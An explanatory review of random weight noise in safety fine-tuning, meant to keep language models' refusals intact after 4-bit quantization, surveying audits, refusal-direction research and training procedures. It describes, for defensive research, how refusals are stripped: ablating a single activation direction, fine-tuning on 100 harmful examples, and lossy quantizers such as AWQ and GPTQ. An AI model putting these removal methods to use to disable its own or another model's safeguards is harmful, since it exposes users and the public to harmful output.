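# Random weight noise during safety fine-tuning of language models

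## Refusal training, quantization and weight noise

Random weight noise during safety fine-tuning is meant to keep a language model refusing harmful requests after someone has compressed it. While the model is learning to refuse, the developer adds small random numbers to its weights, the millions or billions of numbers its behaviour depends on, so that refusal does not come to depend on their exact values. Developers usually release each weight at 16 bits, but people who run models on their own laptops and phones mostly use smaller copies, made by rounding every weight to one of a few values, a process called quantization. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, puts a 4-bit copy at roughly a quarter of the original's size, with nearly the same ability. However, the developer tested the refusals of the original, and audits of the copies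 disagree about how well those refusals survive.

### Teaching a model to refuse

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to continue text but not to refuse requests. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful requests to two pretrained models. Llama-2-7B complied with 68.6 per cent of them and Gemma-7B with 85.4 per cent. Refusal fine-tuning trains a model further on pairs of requests and the replies it should give. One pair might match the request "Provide detailed instructions on how to break into someone's house" with a reply that opens "I cannot fulfill your request". Both phrases come from an exchange with Llama-2's chat version printed in the paper.

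Training raises the probability of the desired reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For a request x and a reply made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the probability that the model gives to a token after everything before it. The loss is low when the model finds each word of the refusal likely, and every training step moves the weights slightly in a direction that lowers it.

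A model that saw only refusals would learn to refuse everything, so developers mix in harmless requests with ordinary answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that a mixture with about 5 per cent refusal pairs is often enough for safe replies to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) also reports a large gain in safety from a small set of examples, and exaggerated caution when the set grew too big. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses 80 harmful requests, answered in rotation with eight short refusals, and 80 harmless instructions with answers from GPT-4o. Training makes three passes through these 160 pairs, with eight pairs per update, for a total of 60 weight updates. Large developers usually add a stage of preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse replies.

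The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests with which the model complies; lower is safer. The requests are ones that were not used in training, and a judge labels each of the model's replies. Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge. They used the term "attack success rate" only for tests with a deliberate attack and otherwise called it the "harmfulness rate", but calculated both the same way. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tested 159 requests from the HarmBench collection and scored the replies with HarmBench's own classifier. In other experiments they also used a simpler method, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which detects memorized refusals but does not show whether a reply contains anything harmful.

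The measured rate of harmful compliance depends heavily on the test set-up and the judge. Arditi and colleagues tested a Llama-2 model whose refusals they had deliberately disabled, and it complied with 22.6 per cent of requests under its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and with 79.9 per cent without one. In one of Kaya's tests, an automatic judge rated 21.1 per cent of a model's replies harmful, while Kaya rated 38.3 per cent harmful. Most replies in that test were cut off at 128 tokens. The judge tended to count a reply only if it contained the harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to deliver it. Comparing rates across studies is therefore risky, and it is much safer to compare a model with its quantized copy on the same requests and with the same judge.

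### Why small changes of the weights might undo it

Refusals tend to begin with similar words. Llama-2's 7B chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of its replies to the 330 requests. Qi and colleagues found that safety training had changed the model's probabilities mostly over these first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. When they started the replies of the Llama-2 model without safety training with "I apologize, but I cannot", its attack success rate dropped from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model continued with harmful content in 42.1 per cent of cases.

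A lot therefore depends on the refusal margin, which is how much more log-probability the model gives to starting a refusal than to starting to comply. A weight change that pushes this margin below zero can turn the whole reply from a refusal into compliance, even if it doesn't affect how the model continues after the opening. A small amount of harmful training can be enough. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent after six updates.

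Arditi and colleagues found a similar concentration in a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent each token while the model reads a prompt. They averaged the activations over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones, which gave a single direction. In 13 chat models with up to 72 billion weights, erasing the activations' component along that direction stopped the model from refusing, and adding the direction made it refuse harmless requests, such as one for the benefits of yoga. A simple edit to the weight matrices makes the erasure permanent, and it raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 7.0 to 79.2 per cent for Qwen 7B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) qualifies this finding by showing that eleven kinds of refusal had measurably different directions, although steering a model along any of them led to much the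 same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

Other training can push refusal deeper into a reply. The staged curriculum in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. There is still no general solution. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models, and no method spread refusal beyond a few fragile components while also fully preserving general ability and leaving refusal open to small corrections.

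These results make it plausible that rounding could damage refusal, but they do not establish it. Six steps of hostile training and an edit along the refusal direction both target refusal, whereas ordinary rounding does not. An untargeted change spread over billions of weights usually has only a small component along any one direction. Rounding may still be a concern because, according to *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), safety training makes relatively small adjustments to the weights, so a generic disturbance may not need to be large to weaken its effect.

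### Rounding to 4 bits

Four bits can represent sixteen values, which a quantizer numbers 0 to 15. Suppose a group contains five weights: −0.300, −0.112, 0.021, 0.174 and 0.450. Their range is 0.750. Sixteen evenly spaced values have fifteen gaps, so the rounding step Δ, the distance between neighbouring storable values, is 0.750 / 15 = 0.05. For each weight, the quantizer subtracts the minimum, divides by Δ and rounds to the nearest integer. To recover a weight, the software multiplies the integer by Δ and adds the minimum back.

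| Original weight | Steps above the minimum | Stored integer | Recovered weight | Rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.300 | 0 | 0 | −0.300 | 0 |
| −0.112 | 3.76 | 4 | −0.100 | +0.012 |
| 0.021 | 6.42 | 6 | 0.000 | −0.021 |
| 0.174 | 9.48 | 9 | 0.150 | −0.024 |
| 0.450 | 15 | 15 | 0.450 | 0 |

The file stores the five integers, the minimum and the step. No error exceeds half a step, or 0.025. A small difference in a weight can change the direction in which rounding moves it. If the fourth weight were 0.176, the quantizer would store 10 and recover 0.200, and the error would be +0.024 instead of −0.024. With 8 bits there are 255 gaps, so the step and the largest possible error are both seventeen times smaller.

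A single large weight increases the step for every weight that shares it. If the largest of the five had been 1.200, the step would have doubled to 0.1. Practical quantizers therefore divide the weights into small groups and give each group its own step, which takes extra storage. In the builds that Kaya tested, "4-bit" storage actually took 4.5 bits per weight with groups of 64 weights and 5 bits with groups of 32.

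The common quantizers choose the integers differently. Round-to-nearest rounds each weight separately, as in the example. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in turn and after each one adjusts those still unrounded, so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. AWQ (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) uses sample text to find the weights that handle the strongest signals and scales them up before rounding, which shrinks their relative error. The GGUF formats of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, round weights in blocks of 32 or, in newer variants such as Q4_K_M, in blocks of 256 with finer subdivisions, as *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) explains.

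GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to calibrate quantization, and GGUF files can also draw on sample text through an optional "importance matrix", so two people who quantize the same model can end up with different weights. Often neither is the model's developer. Making a GGUF copy takes one command, and llama.cpp's documentation points to a web page that does it with no installation. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) traced downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, between 2020 and 2025. They found a fivefold rise in the use of quantization and a new layer of intermediaries who quantize and repackage other people's models.

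In August 2026, Wang and Buyya (*EvoCache*, 2026) found that 61 of the 100 most-downloaded models in GGUF form came from at least two independent publishers. In 738 cases, different publishers offered the same model in the same format, and in 724 of these they had no identical file in common. Some of the differences are only in labels and layout, but of the 42 pairs of files that Wang and Buyya examined closely, 23 differed because the publishers had calibrated differently. A developer who wants refusal to survive quantization cannot test every copy in advance, since most copies do not exist when the model is released.

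### Shaking the weights at random

Weight noise fits this situation because it requires no knowledge of the eventual quantizer. At each training step the developer draws a fresh random number for every weight, adds it, measures the refusal loss at the shaken weights and uses the result to update the unshaken ones. Over many steps the training comes to minimize the smoothed loss,

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + ε)],

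the average of the ordinary loss over random shakes ε, where the noise scale σ is the standard deviation of the number added to each weight. A model that refuses only at its exact weights does badly on this measure, because many of the shakes land where the loss is high. Liu and colleagues express the fragility as a gap: the average loss under noise minus the loss at the exact weights. Their own method estimates how to update a model from its safety losses at randomly shaken weights, after ordinary refusal training has finished.

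Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a stricter alternative to random weight noise. At each step, it approximates the weight change within a size limit that raises the loss most, and trains the model to withstand that change. This normally requires a second gradient computation per step, which roughly doubles the training compute. It also prepares the model for a damaging change that an ordinary quantizer isn't designed to produce. Random noise takes less compute, but only trains refusal to hold up on average.

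Whether that is enough depends partly on how strong the noise is. Noise much smaller than the rounding error disturbs the weights less than quantization will, while very strong noise can damage the model's other abilities as well as its refusals. The rounding step is a natural reference for setting the noise strength, but it varies between groups of weights and, for the same range, is seventeen times larger at 4 bits than at 8.

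Training with random noise may not protect a model against quantization, because rounding error is not random. The weight 0.174 in the example moves down by 0.024 every time anyone quantizes that group in that way, and GPTQ also adjusts later weights to compensate for errors in earlier ones. A model could keep its refusals under nearly all random noise of a given size and still lose them to the particular error its quantizer introduces. Kaya similarly distinguishes between changes in a 4-bit copy's behaviour that come from its specific rounding error and changes that any disturbance of that size would cause. Noise training addresses the right problem if any disturbance of that size would cause the change, but it may not help if the specific error is responsible.

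## What quantization does to refusal in released models

Some quantized copies refuse almost exactly as the original model does, while others have lost most of their refusals. Researchers audit this by quantizing a released model in a standard way, sending the original and the copy the same harmful requests, and comparing the replies. They don't try to make the copy unsafe, so any loss of refusal is a side effect of ordinary compression.

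### Large losses in some 4-bit builds

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses of refusal. Kadadekar tested six models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights, using GGUF copies at several levels from 8 bits down to 2 and 4-bit copies made with AWQ and GPTQ, for a total of 51 combinations of model and format, including the baselines. Each combination answered 468 safety prompts, including plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals), and 735 prompts used to measure general answer quality.

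Kadadekar looked for builds whose refusal rate had fallen by at least 10 percentage points while their quality had fallen by no more than 2. Nine builds met both criteria. Seven of them were among the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. Llama 3.2 1B lost 68 points under GPTQ and 62 under AWQ, and Llama 3.2 3B lost 21 and 23 respectively. Two further builds, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, lost quality as well as refusal, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

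The GGUF builds retained refusal much better. The changes in the table are based on labels from a language model, Gemma 3 12B, which marked each reply as a refusal or not.

| Format | Builds tested | Builds with stable quality and a large loss of refusal | Largest judged change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 (8-bit GGUF) | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
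| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ (4-bit) | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Bit width alone cannot explain these results, because Q4_K_M, AWQ and GPTQ all store weights in about 4 bits. The choice of quantizer seems to matter more, although software may also have contributed. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds through llama.cpp and the others through separate AWQ and GPTQ programs. The GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B scored 8.5 points higher than its baseline on BERTScore, a measure of how close an answer's meaning is to a reference answer. Rounding would not normally improve a model's answers that much, which suggests something besides the weights differed between the two set-ups.

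The headline figures also depend on how refusals are counted. The loss of 68 points comes from a search for stock refusal phrases. *Technical Report 134 v3*, from the same project, reports a loss of 44 points for that build when the judge model counts refusals. For one copy of Mistral 7B, the phrase search and the judge gave refusal rates 65 points apart, so the losses of 12 and 16 points in Mistral's GPTQ and AWQ builds are less reliable than the losses in the small Llama models. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies and agreed with the first judge, Gemma, on 89.9 per cent of them. Using its labels did not remove any build from the list of dangerous ones.

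### Audits that found smaller changes

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a much more reassuring result with one of the same quantizers. They compared nine models at 16 bits with 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ copies, and used six judge models to label about 322,000 replies. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit copy's attack success rate was no higher than the original's. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest refusals before quantization. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 per cent.

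Prasad and Pal also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At the highest temperature they tried, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53 per cent for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed little. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Lower temperatures are not always safer. *Q-resafe*, a 2025 paper on repairing quantized models, gives an example in which lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 drew a harmful reply from Llama-2's 7B chat model. An audit that takes one random reply per request can therefore mistake random variation between replies for an effect of rounding.

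The quantizer that best preserves safety in one model may be the worst for another. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) put 1,067 sensitive questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B before and after quantizing them with AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# and AQLM. Llama's replies were safe 93.1 per cent of the time at full precision, 93.3 per cent after 4-bit QUIK, 89.5 after AWQ and 84.4 after QuIP#. Mistral's share of safe replies fell from 84.8 per cent to 83.1 under AWQ and to 76.4 under QUIK, the method that had worked best for Llama.

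Kharinaev and colleagues also paid five linguists to rate some of Llama's replies. The raters found 7.4 per cent of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8 per cent after 4-bit quantization with QUIK and 13.5 per cent after 2-bit quantization with QuIP#. A further 6.3 per cent of the 2-bit model's replies were gibberish or repetition, compared with 0.7 per cent for the original.

Broken output can make refusal harder to measure. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that plain 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-1.7B fulfilled from 56.7 to 77.6 per cent. The share of replies stuck in repetitive loops also rose, from 3 to 42 per cent. In one such reply, the model answered a request for an insult with circular sentences about "insinuating". Some of the measured increase in compliance may therefore come from incoherent replies that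 the judge counted as fulfilling the request.

The larger Qwen3-4B stayed coherent and changed less. Out of 300 harmful requests, it fulfilled 44 at full precision, 57 after plain 4-bit rounding and 33 after AWQ. These differences could be due to chance. The change was clearer on requests to deceive someone, where compliance rose from 42.7 to 53.7 per cent with plain 4-bit rounding.

Another audit of Qwen3-1.7B found no loss of refusal. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) sent 313 forbidden requests to six models at 16 bits, at 8 bits and in NF4, a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values. Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful replies fell slightly, from 20.4 per cent at 16 bits to 18.8 per cent in NF4. None of the six models gave noticeably more harmful replies in NF4 than at 16 bits.

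At 8 bits, the changes were small in nearly every test, which fits the much smaller rounding step. In Prosvirnin and colleagues' audit, the harmful share changed by less than 3 points for every model. Agnihotri and colleagues found a drop of 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B and a rise of 3.1 points for the smaller model.

### Why the results differ

The 4-bit AWQ builds show how far apart the findings are, even for a single quantizer.

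| Model | Audit | Measure | Change from the original (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Kadadekar | refusals, by phrase search | 61.8 fewer |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Kadadekar | refusals, by phrase search | 22.7 fewer |
| SmolLM3-3B | Prasad and Pal | attack success rate | 17.5 higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Kharinaev and colleagues | safe replies | 3.6 fewer |
| Mistral 7B | Kharinaev and colleagues | safe replies | 1.7 fewer |
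| Qwen3-1.7B | Agnihotri and colleagues | harmful requests fulfilled | 3.6 more |
| Qwen3-4B | Agnihotri and colleagues | harmful requests fulfilled | 3.7 fewer |

The large losses are all in models with 3 billion weights or fewer, though Qwen3-1.7B, which is also small, lost little. One plausible reason is that the models with large losses had narrow refusal margins before quantization. Prasad and Pal's result for SmolLM3-3B is some evidence for this, but the audits use different requests, settings and judges, so they can't confirm it.

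How refusals are counted may explain as much of the spread as the models do. Phrase search is especially unreliable for models that refuse in unusual words. Prosvirnin and colleagues included a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training, which tends to explain that a request is illegal and then offer an alternative. Their phrase search found no refusals in its replies to the 313 forbidden requests. Judges also differ: in tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, full-precision Qwen3-4B complied with 14.7 per cent of requests according to one judge and 35.9 per cent of a largely overlapping set according to another.

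### Why quality scores miss the loss

People who make quantized copies usually check perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to ordinary text. The score averages over thousands of tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, which contains no harmful requests. Refusal depends largely on a few tokens after such a request, so a copy can lose its refusals without any visible change in perplexity.

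Perplexity can favour the less safe model. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a perplexity of 6.14 for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 7.23 for the version with safety training. The pretrained versions of Llama-2 7B and Qwen2 7B also had lower perplexity than their chat versions. Perplexity could therefore improve if rounding moved a chat model back towards its pretrained state. Calibrated quantizers have a related weakness because the sample text that guides them is usually ordinary prose. According to *Q-resafe* (2025), safety falls even when the sample text is harmless, and falls further at lower bit widths.

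In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou rounded the key–value cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, and left the weights alone. Mistral 7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3 per cent. Rounding the cache is a different operation from rounding the weights, so the figure does not carry over to weight quantization, but perplexity is a weak check on refusal in both cases.

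Scores that compare a model's answers with reference answers do no better at predicting safety. Kadadekar paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. BERTScore, for example, correlated positively with refusal in three models and negatively in the other three. So a developer could not pick a quality threshold above which every quantized copy would be safe.

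Some safety benchmarks can miss changes in refusal. SafetyBench, for example, asks multiple-choice questions about what is safe. Kharinaev and colleagues gave it to Llama 3.1 8B and to a version whose refusals had been deliberately removed, and both scored 73.9 per cent. On open-ended questions, however, 93.1 per cent of the original model's replies were safe, compared with 63.3 per cent of the altered version's. Wee and colleagues relied on SafetyBench to show that 4-bit rounding of both weights and activations erodes safety, so their results reflect a model's knowledge of safety more than its refusals. Refusal tests can also miss other harms. In Tech Policy Press' *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, quantized models kept refusing harmful requests but volunteered stereotypes in about a quarter of their open-ended answers.

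### What a hardening method would have to achieve

An audit can identify which builds changed but not why, and Kadadekar found little when looking for a cause inside the models. The refusal direction in every AWQ and GPTQ copy had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original's, even in copies that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts absorbed 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of safe and dangerous builds. The clearest sign was that builds that lost refusals also tended to lose their stock openings and begin their remaining refusals in more varied ways. This fits the earlier finding that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens.

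Quantization can also shift a model's internal state without making its replies more harmful. Prosvirnin and colleagues identified the words a model's activations favoured just before it began its reply. In the NF4 copies of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, compliance words became relatively more prominent on dangerous prompts, though the replies were no more harmful. The method depends on a fixed word list and does not establish what causes a refusal, but the result suggests that an audit of replies could miss a narrowing of the margin by which a model favours refusal if that margin stays above zero.

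These audits also cannot show whether weight noise would have helped, because each starts from a finished model. Testing that requires training the same model with and without noise, then applying the same quantizer to both versions. Kaya addresses the separate question of cause by comparing real rounding error with random noise of the same size. Liu and colleagues quantized some of the models they had trained to withstand random perturbation.

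The audits suggest that a hardening method needs to preserve refusals at 4 bits with AWQ and GPTQ, on both small and large models, and preferably at 2 or 3 bits too. It should also work across quantizers, because their ranking changes from model to model. Keeping refusals at 8 bits is weak evidence that the method works, because there is usually little loss to prevent. Q4_K_M is also a weak test, at least on the models that Kadadekar examined.

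A model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so an evaluation should also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. Prosvirnin and colleagues did this with 320 harmless prompts that sound alarming. Gemma 2 9B refused 95.8 per cent of the forbidden requests and 14.7 per cent of the harmless ones, while Qwen3-8B refused 75.4 and 4.1 per cent. Quantization changed the refusal rate on harmless prompts by at most about one percentage point in any of their six models. If a noise-trained model refuses many more harmless requests than an ordinary one, the training is therefore a likelier cause than quantization, and the comparison should include both models before and after quantization.

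## How noise is added during safety fine-tuning

Adding weight noise changes only a few lines of an ordinary refusal fine-tuning program. The developer keeps the same training pairs, loss and optimizer, but adds random noise to the weights while the model processes each batch. The procedure below combines two published methods. Its update rule comes from *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2024), which used it to train image classifiers. Its pair of losses follows *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models to lose hazardous knowledge while keeping their other abilities.

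### One training step

1. Take a batch of harmful requests with refusals and a batch of harmless requests with ordinary answers.
2. For each weight matrix W, draw a matrix ε of the same shape, filled with independent random numbers of mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. Add ε to W.
4. Run the model on both batches at the noisy weights and compute the loss L = L_refusal + λ · L_harmless, where λ sets how much the harmless answers count.
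5. Work backwards through the model to get the gradient g, which gives the effect on L of a small change in each weight.
6. Subtract ε, which restores W.
7. Update the clean weights: W ← W − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

Let θ be all the weights. The update step is then θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε), which computes the gradient at the noisy weights but applies the update to the clean ones.

If the noise drawn for the weight of 0.174 in the rounding example is +0.011, the model runs with 0.185. The program then restores the weight to 0.174 and applies the update. With a gradient of 0.4 at the noisy weight and a learning rate of 0.001, the update lowers the weight by 0.0004, to 0.1736. The noise in this example is more than 25 times larger than the update.

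The noise from each step has to be removed before the next step adds more. Otherwise it would accumulate, and after T steps its standard deviation would be σ√T. In a short run of 60 updates, like the one in *Before Retrieval Begins*, that is nearly eight times the intended σ, which would obscure the small weight changes that teach refusal.

Subtracting the noise does not always restore a weight exactly in 16-bit arithmetic, so a program may keep a clean copy instead. Many training programs already hold a 32-bit copy of the weights for updating and convert it to 16 bits for each pass. Li, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Flat-LoRA* that a program can add the noise during this conversion. The 32-bit copy then stays unchanged, and the program has no noise to subtract.

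### How often to redraw it

Redrawing the noise during fine-tuning trains the model to refuse at many points around the clean weights. If a single draw ε were reused for the whole run, training at θ + ε would be ordinary fine-tuning of a slightly different model. The model would learn to refuse at that one shifted point, and removing the noise at the end would move it to weights that training had never tested.

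Developers usually draw noise once per update and apply it to all the examples in the batch. A separate draw for each example would average out more of the randomness, but each example would then need its own copy of the model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Dynamic Reweighting* (2021) describes the same problem for other weight changes. When a batch is too large for the GPU, the developer can split it into pieces and add up their gradients before the update. As a compromise, the program can then draw new noise for each piece, which requires no extra passes through the model. Liu and colleagues accumulate gradients over eight pieces of one example each, which would allow eight draws per update. In their random-noise variant, Fan and colleagues use three draws per update.

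Redrawing the noise once per epoch (one pass through the training data) is much weaker than redrawing it at every update. In a run of 60 updates over three epochs, it gives three draws instead of 60, and the model trains on the same noise for 20 updates in a row. Papers don't always make clear which schedule they use. In *Taming Sensitive Weights*, Wang and Yang (2024) say that they add an independent sample at each step, but they describe an implementation that samples at the start of each epoch. They trained for only three to six epochs, so the difference could matter a lot.

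### Gaussian or uniform noise

Uniform noise imitates rounding more closely. Round-to-nearest moves a weight by at most half a rounding step, so the natural imitation is

ŵ = w + Δ · u, with u drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5.

With a step of 0.05, uniform noise moves a weight of 0.174 to a random value between 0.149 and 0.199, whereas the real quantizer always stores 0.150. Gaussian noise has no hard limit, and if it has the same standard deviation as the uniform noise, about 8 per cent of draws exceed half a step in either direction. Rounding to the nearest value never changes a weight by more than half a step.

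However, Gaussian noise has practical advantages. *Gaussian Weight Sampling for Scalable, Efficient and Stable Pseudo-Quantization Training* (2025) argues that uniform noise needs more numerical precision than low-precision training formats offer and can make training unstable. The paper also notes that the usual way of generating random numbers loads a part of the GPU that is already a bottleneck. A developer who does not know which quantizer will be used has no particular Δ to imitate, and so has much less reason to prefer uniform noise.

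### Where to put the noise and how to scale it

The simplest scheme gives every weight the same σ. Its weakness is that weight matrices differ in size, so the same σ can be trivial in one layer and destructive in another. Flat-LoRA scales the noise to each row of a matrix instead. For row i of a matrix with n columns, the variance of each number is

(σ² / n) · ‖Wᵢ‖²,

where ‖Wᵢ‖ is the length of the row, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The noise in a row then has about σ times the length of the row itself. At σ = 0.05, which Li and colleagues used for Llama 2 7B, that is 5 per cent. They recommend starting with weaker noise and raising it during training.

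A developer targeting a particular quantizer can instead compute the step Δ for each group of weights and scale the noise to it. *RAND* (2023) recommends calculating this scale from the current weights, so that it follows them as they change. However, quantizers group weights differently, and a block of 32 weights can have quite a different step from a block of 128 that contains it. Noise fitted to one format may therefore be too weak or too strong for another. *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses a coarser scheme that multiplies each channel of a layer by a random Gaussian factor. This scales all the weights in a channel together, whereas rounding errors differ from one weight to the next.

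Some schemes vary the noise from weight to weight, and two of them do so in opposite ways. In one variant, Li and colleagues add less noise to weights that have had large gradients in earlier steps, because noise there disturbs training most. Wang and Yang add noise only to the weights with the largest squared gradients, the top 0.05 per cent in LLaMA models and the top 0.5 per cent in the OPT family. They estimate that these weights are typically over 100 times as sensitive as the rest, and they want the model to stop depending on their exact values. Their reasoning seems to suit refusal better, since adding less noise to the weights that refusal depends on would leave it vulnerable to small changes in them. However, a developer would have to find those weights with refusal examples. Wang and Yang used 128 passages of ordinary web text, and the weights that matter for web text may not be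 the ones that matter for declining a harmful request.

Their derivation uses uniform noise one rounding step wide, but their published pseudocode samples it from the whole range between a channel's smallest and largest weights. If the quantizer treated that channel as one group at 4 bits, the noise would be fifteen steps wide.

Liu and colleagues disturb one layer at a time, once with random noise and once by quantizing it, then concentrate later updates on the layers where the safety loss rises most. There is some evidence against disturbing too few layers. When Fan and colleagues trained three layers of a 32-layer model, disturbing the first seven layers made the model more robust to later retraining than disturbing only the three trained layers.

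### Adding a loss at the clean weights

Strong noise can stop training from settling, because each gradient describes a point some distance from the clean weights. Li and colleagues' remedy for image classifiers is to mix the noisy loss with the ordinary one:

L_mixed(θ) = λ · L(θ + ε) + (1 − λ) · L(θ).

Here λ is the share of the noisy loss, which they set to one half. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, one network's accuracy rose from 76.8 per cent with the noisy loss alone to 77.8 per cent with the mixture. They also use a different batch for each term, so part of the gain may come from using twice as much data per update. Wang and Yang also add a clean loss, at half the weight of the noisy one, to protect the model's general ability.

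Refusal training can also compute the refusal loss at the noisy weights and the loss on harmless examples at the clean ones. Fan and colleagues do the equivalent for unlearning. This takes no more passes than ordinary training, which also has to process both sets of examples. However, it doesn't train the model to answer harmless requests at the noisy weights, so the model could refuse too much once its weights are rounded. Computing both losses under noise avoids that gap but disturbs the harmless answers during training.

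### Noise with a low-rank adapter

Many developers do not update all of a model's weights. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while the two thin matrices at rank 8 have about 66,000 in total. After training, the developer usually merges BA into W and releases a single matrix.

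The full merged matrix is the right target for the noise, rather than A and B alone, because the quantizer will round every number in W′, including those that training never changed. The program therefore computes the loss at W + BA + ε and updates only A and B. Because W is frozen, the adapter has to learn refusals that withstand noise in the whole matrix. Li and colleagues show that applying SAM only to A and B perturbs just a small part of the space of possible weight changes. In their comparison on a small language model, accuracy on two tasks was 0.4 and 0.8 points higher with noise on the full matrix than with noise on the adapter, but with three runs each, these gaps are not much larger than the variation between runs.

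The noise matrix is as large as W, so storing it would cancel much of LoRA's memory saving. Flat-LoRA stores only the seed of the random number generator and the length of each row, and regenerates the same noise when it has to remove it. For the matrix above, that means storing one seed and 4,096 lengths instead of 16.8 million numbers.

### What a step costs compared with the alternatives

Training with weight noise takes one forward pass, which runs the model on the examples, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient, per step, the same as ordinary training. On Llama 2 7B, Li and colleagues measured a training time of 7 hours 33 minutes with noise and 7 hours 22 minutes without, and memory use of 23.61 GB with noise and 23.49 GB without.

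SAM uses the same update, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ε), but works out ε from the gradient:

ε = ρ · ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖,

where ρ is the size limit. This is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to a first approximation. The program needs one forward and one backward pass to find ε, and a second pair to get the gradient at θ + ε. The second pair cannot start until the first has finished, so training takes about twice as long. Both pairs must also use the same examples. When Li and colleagues gave them different batches, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5 to 78.3 per cent, about what it reached without SAM. The mixed loss also takes two pairs of passes, but two GPUs can run them at the same time because random noise does not depend on any batch.

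SAM uses the extra pass to find a weight change that raises the loss much more than random noise of the same size. In the same group's test on a trained image classifier, random noise had to be roughly a hundred times larger than SAM's change to raise the loss by a similar amount.

Fake quantization takes ε to be the rounding error, Q(θ) − θ, where Q is the quantizer. The model runs with rounded weights, while training updates the unrounded ones. If a weight moves from 0.174 to 0.173, it still rounds to 0.150 and the loss does not change, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and training would stall. The standard fix is the straight-through estimator, which, as *Differentiable Model Compression via Pseudo Quantization Noise* (2021) explains, treats the derivative of rounding as one. In effect, it computes the gradient at the rounded weights and applies it to the unrounded ones,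 as if the rounding error were constant.

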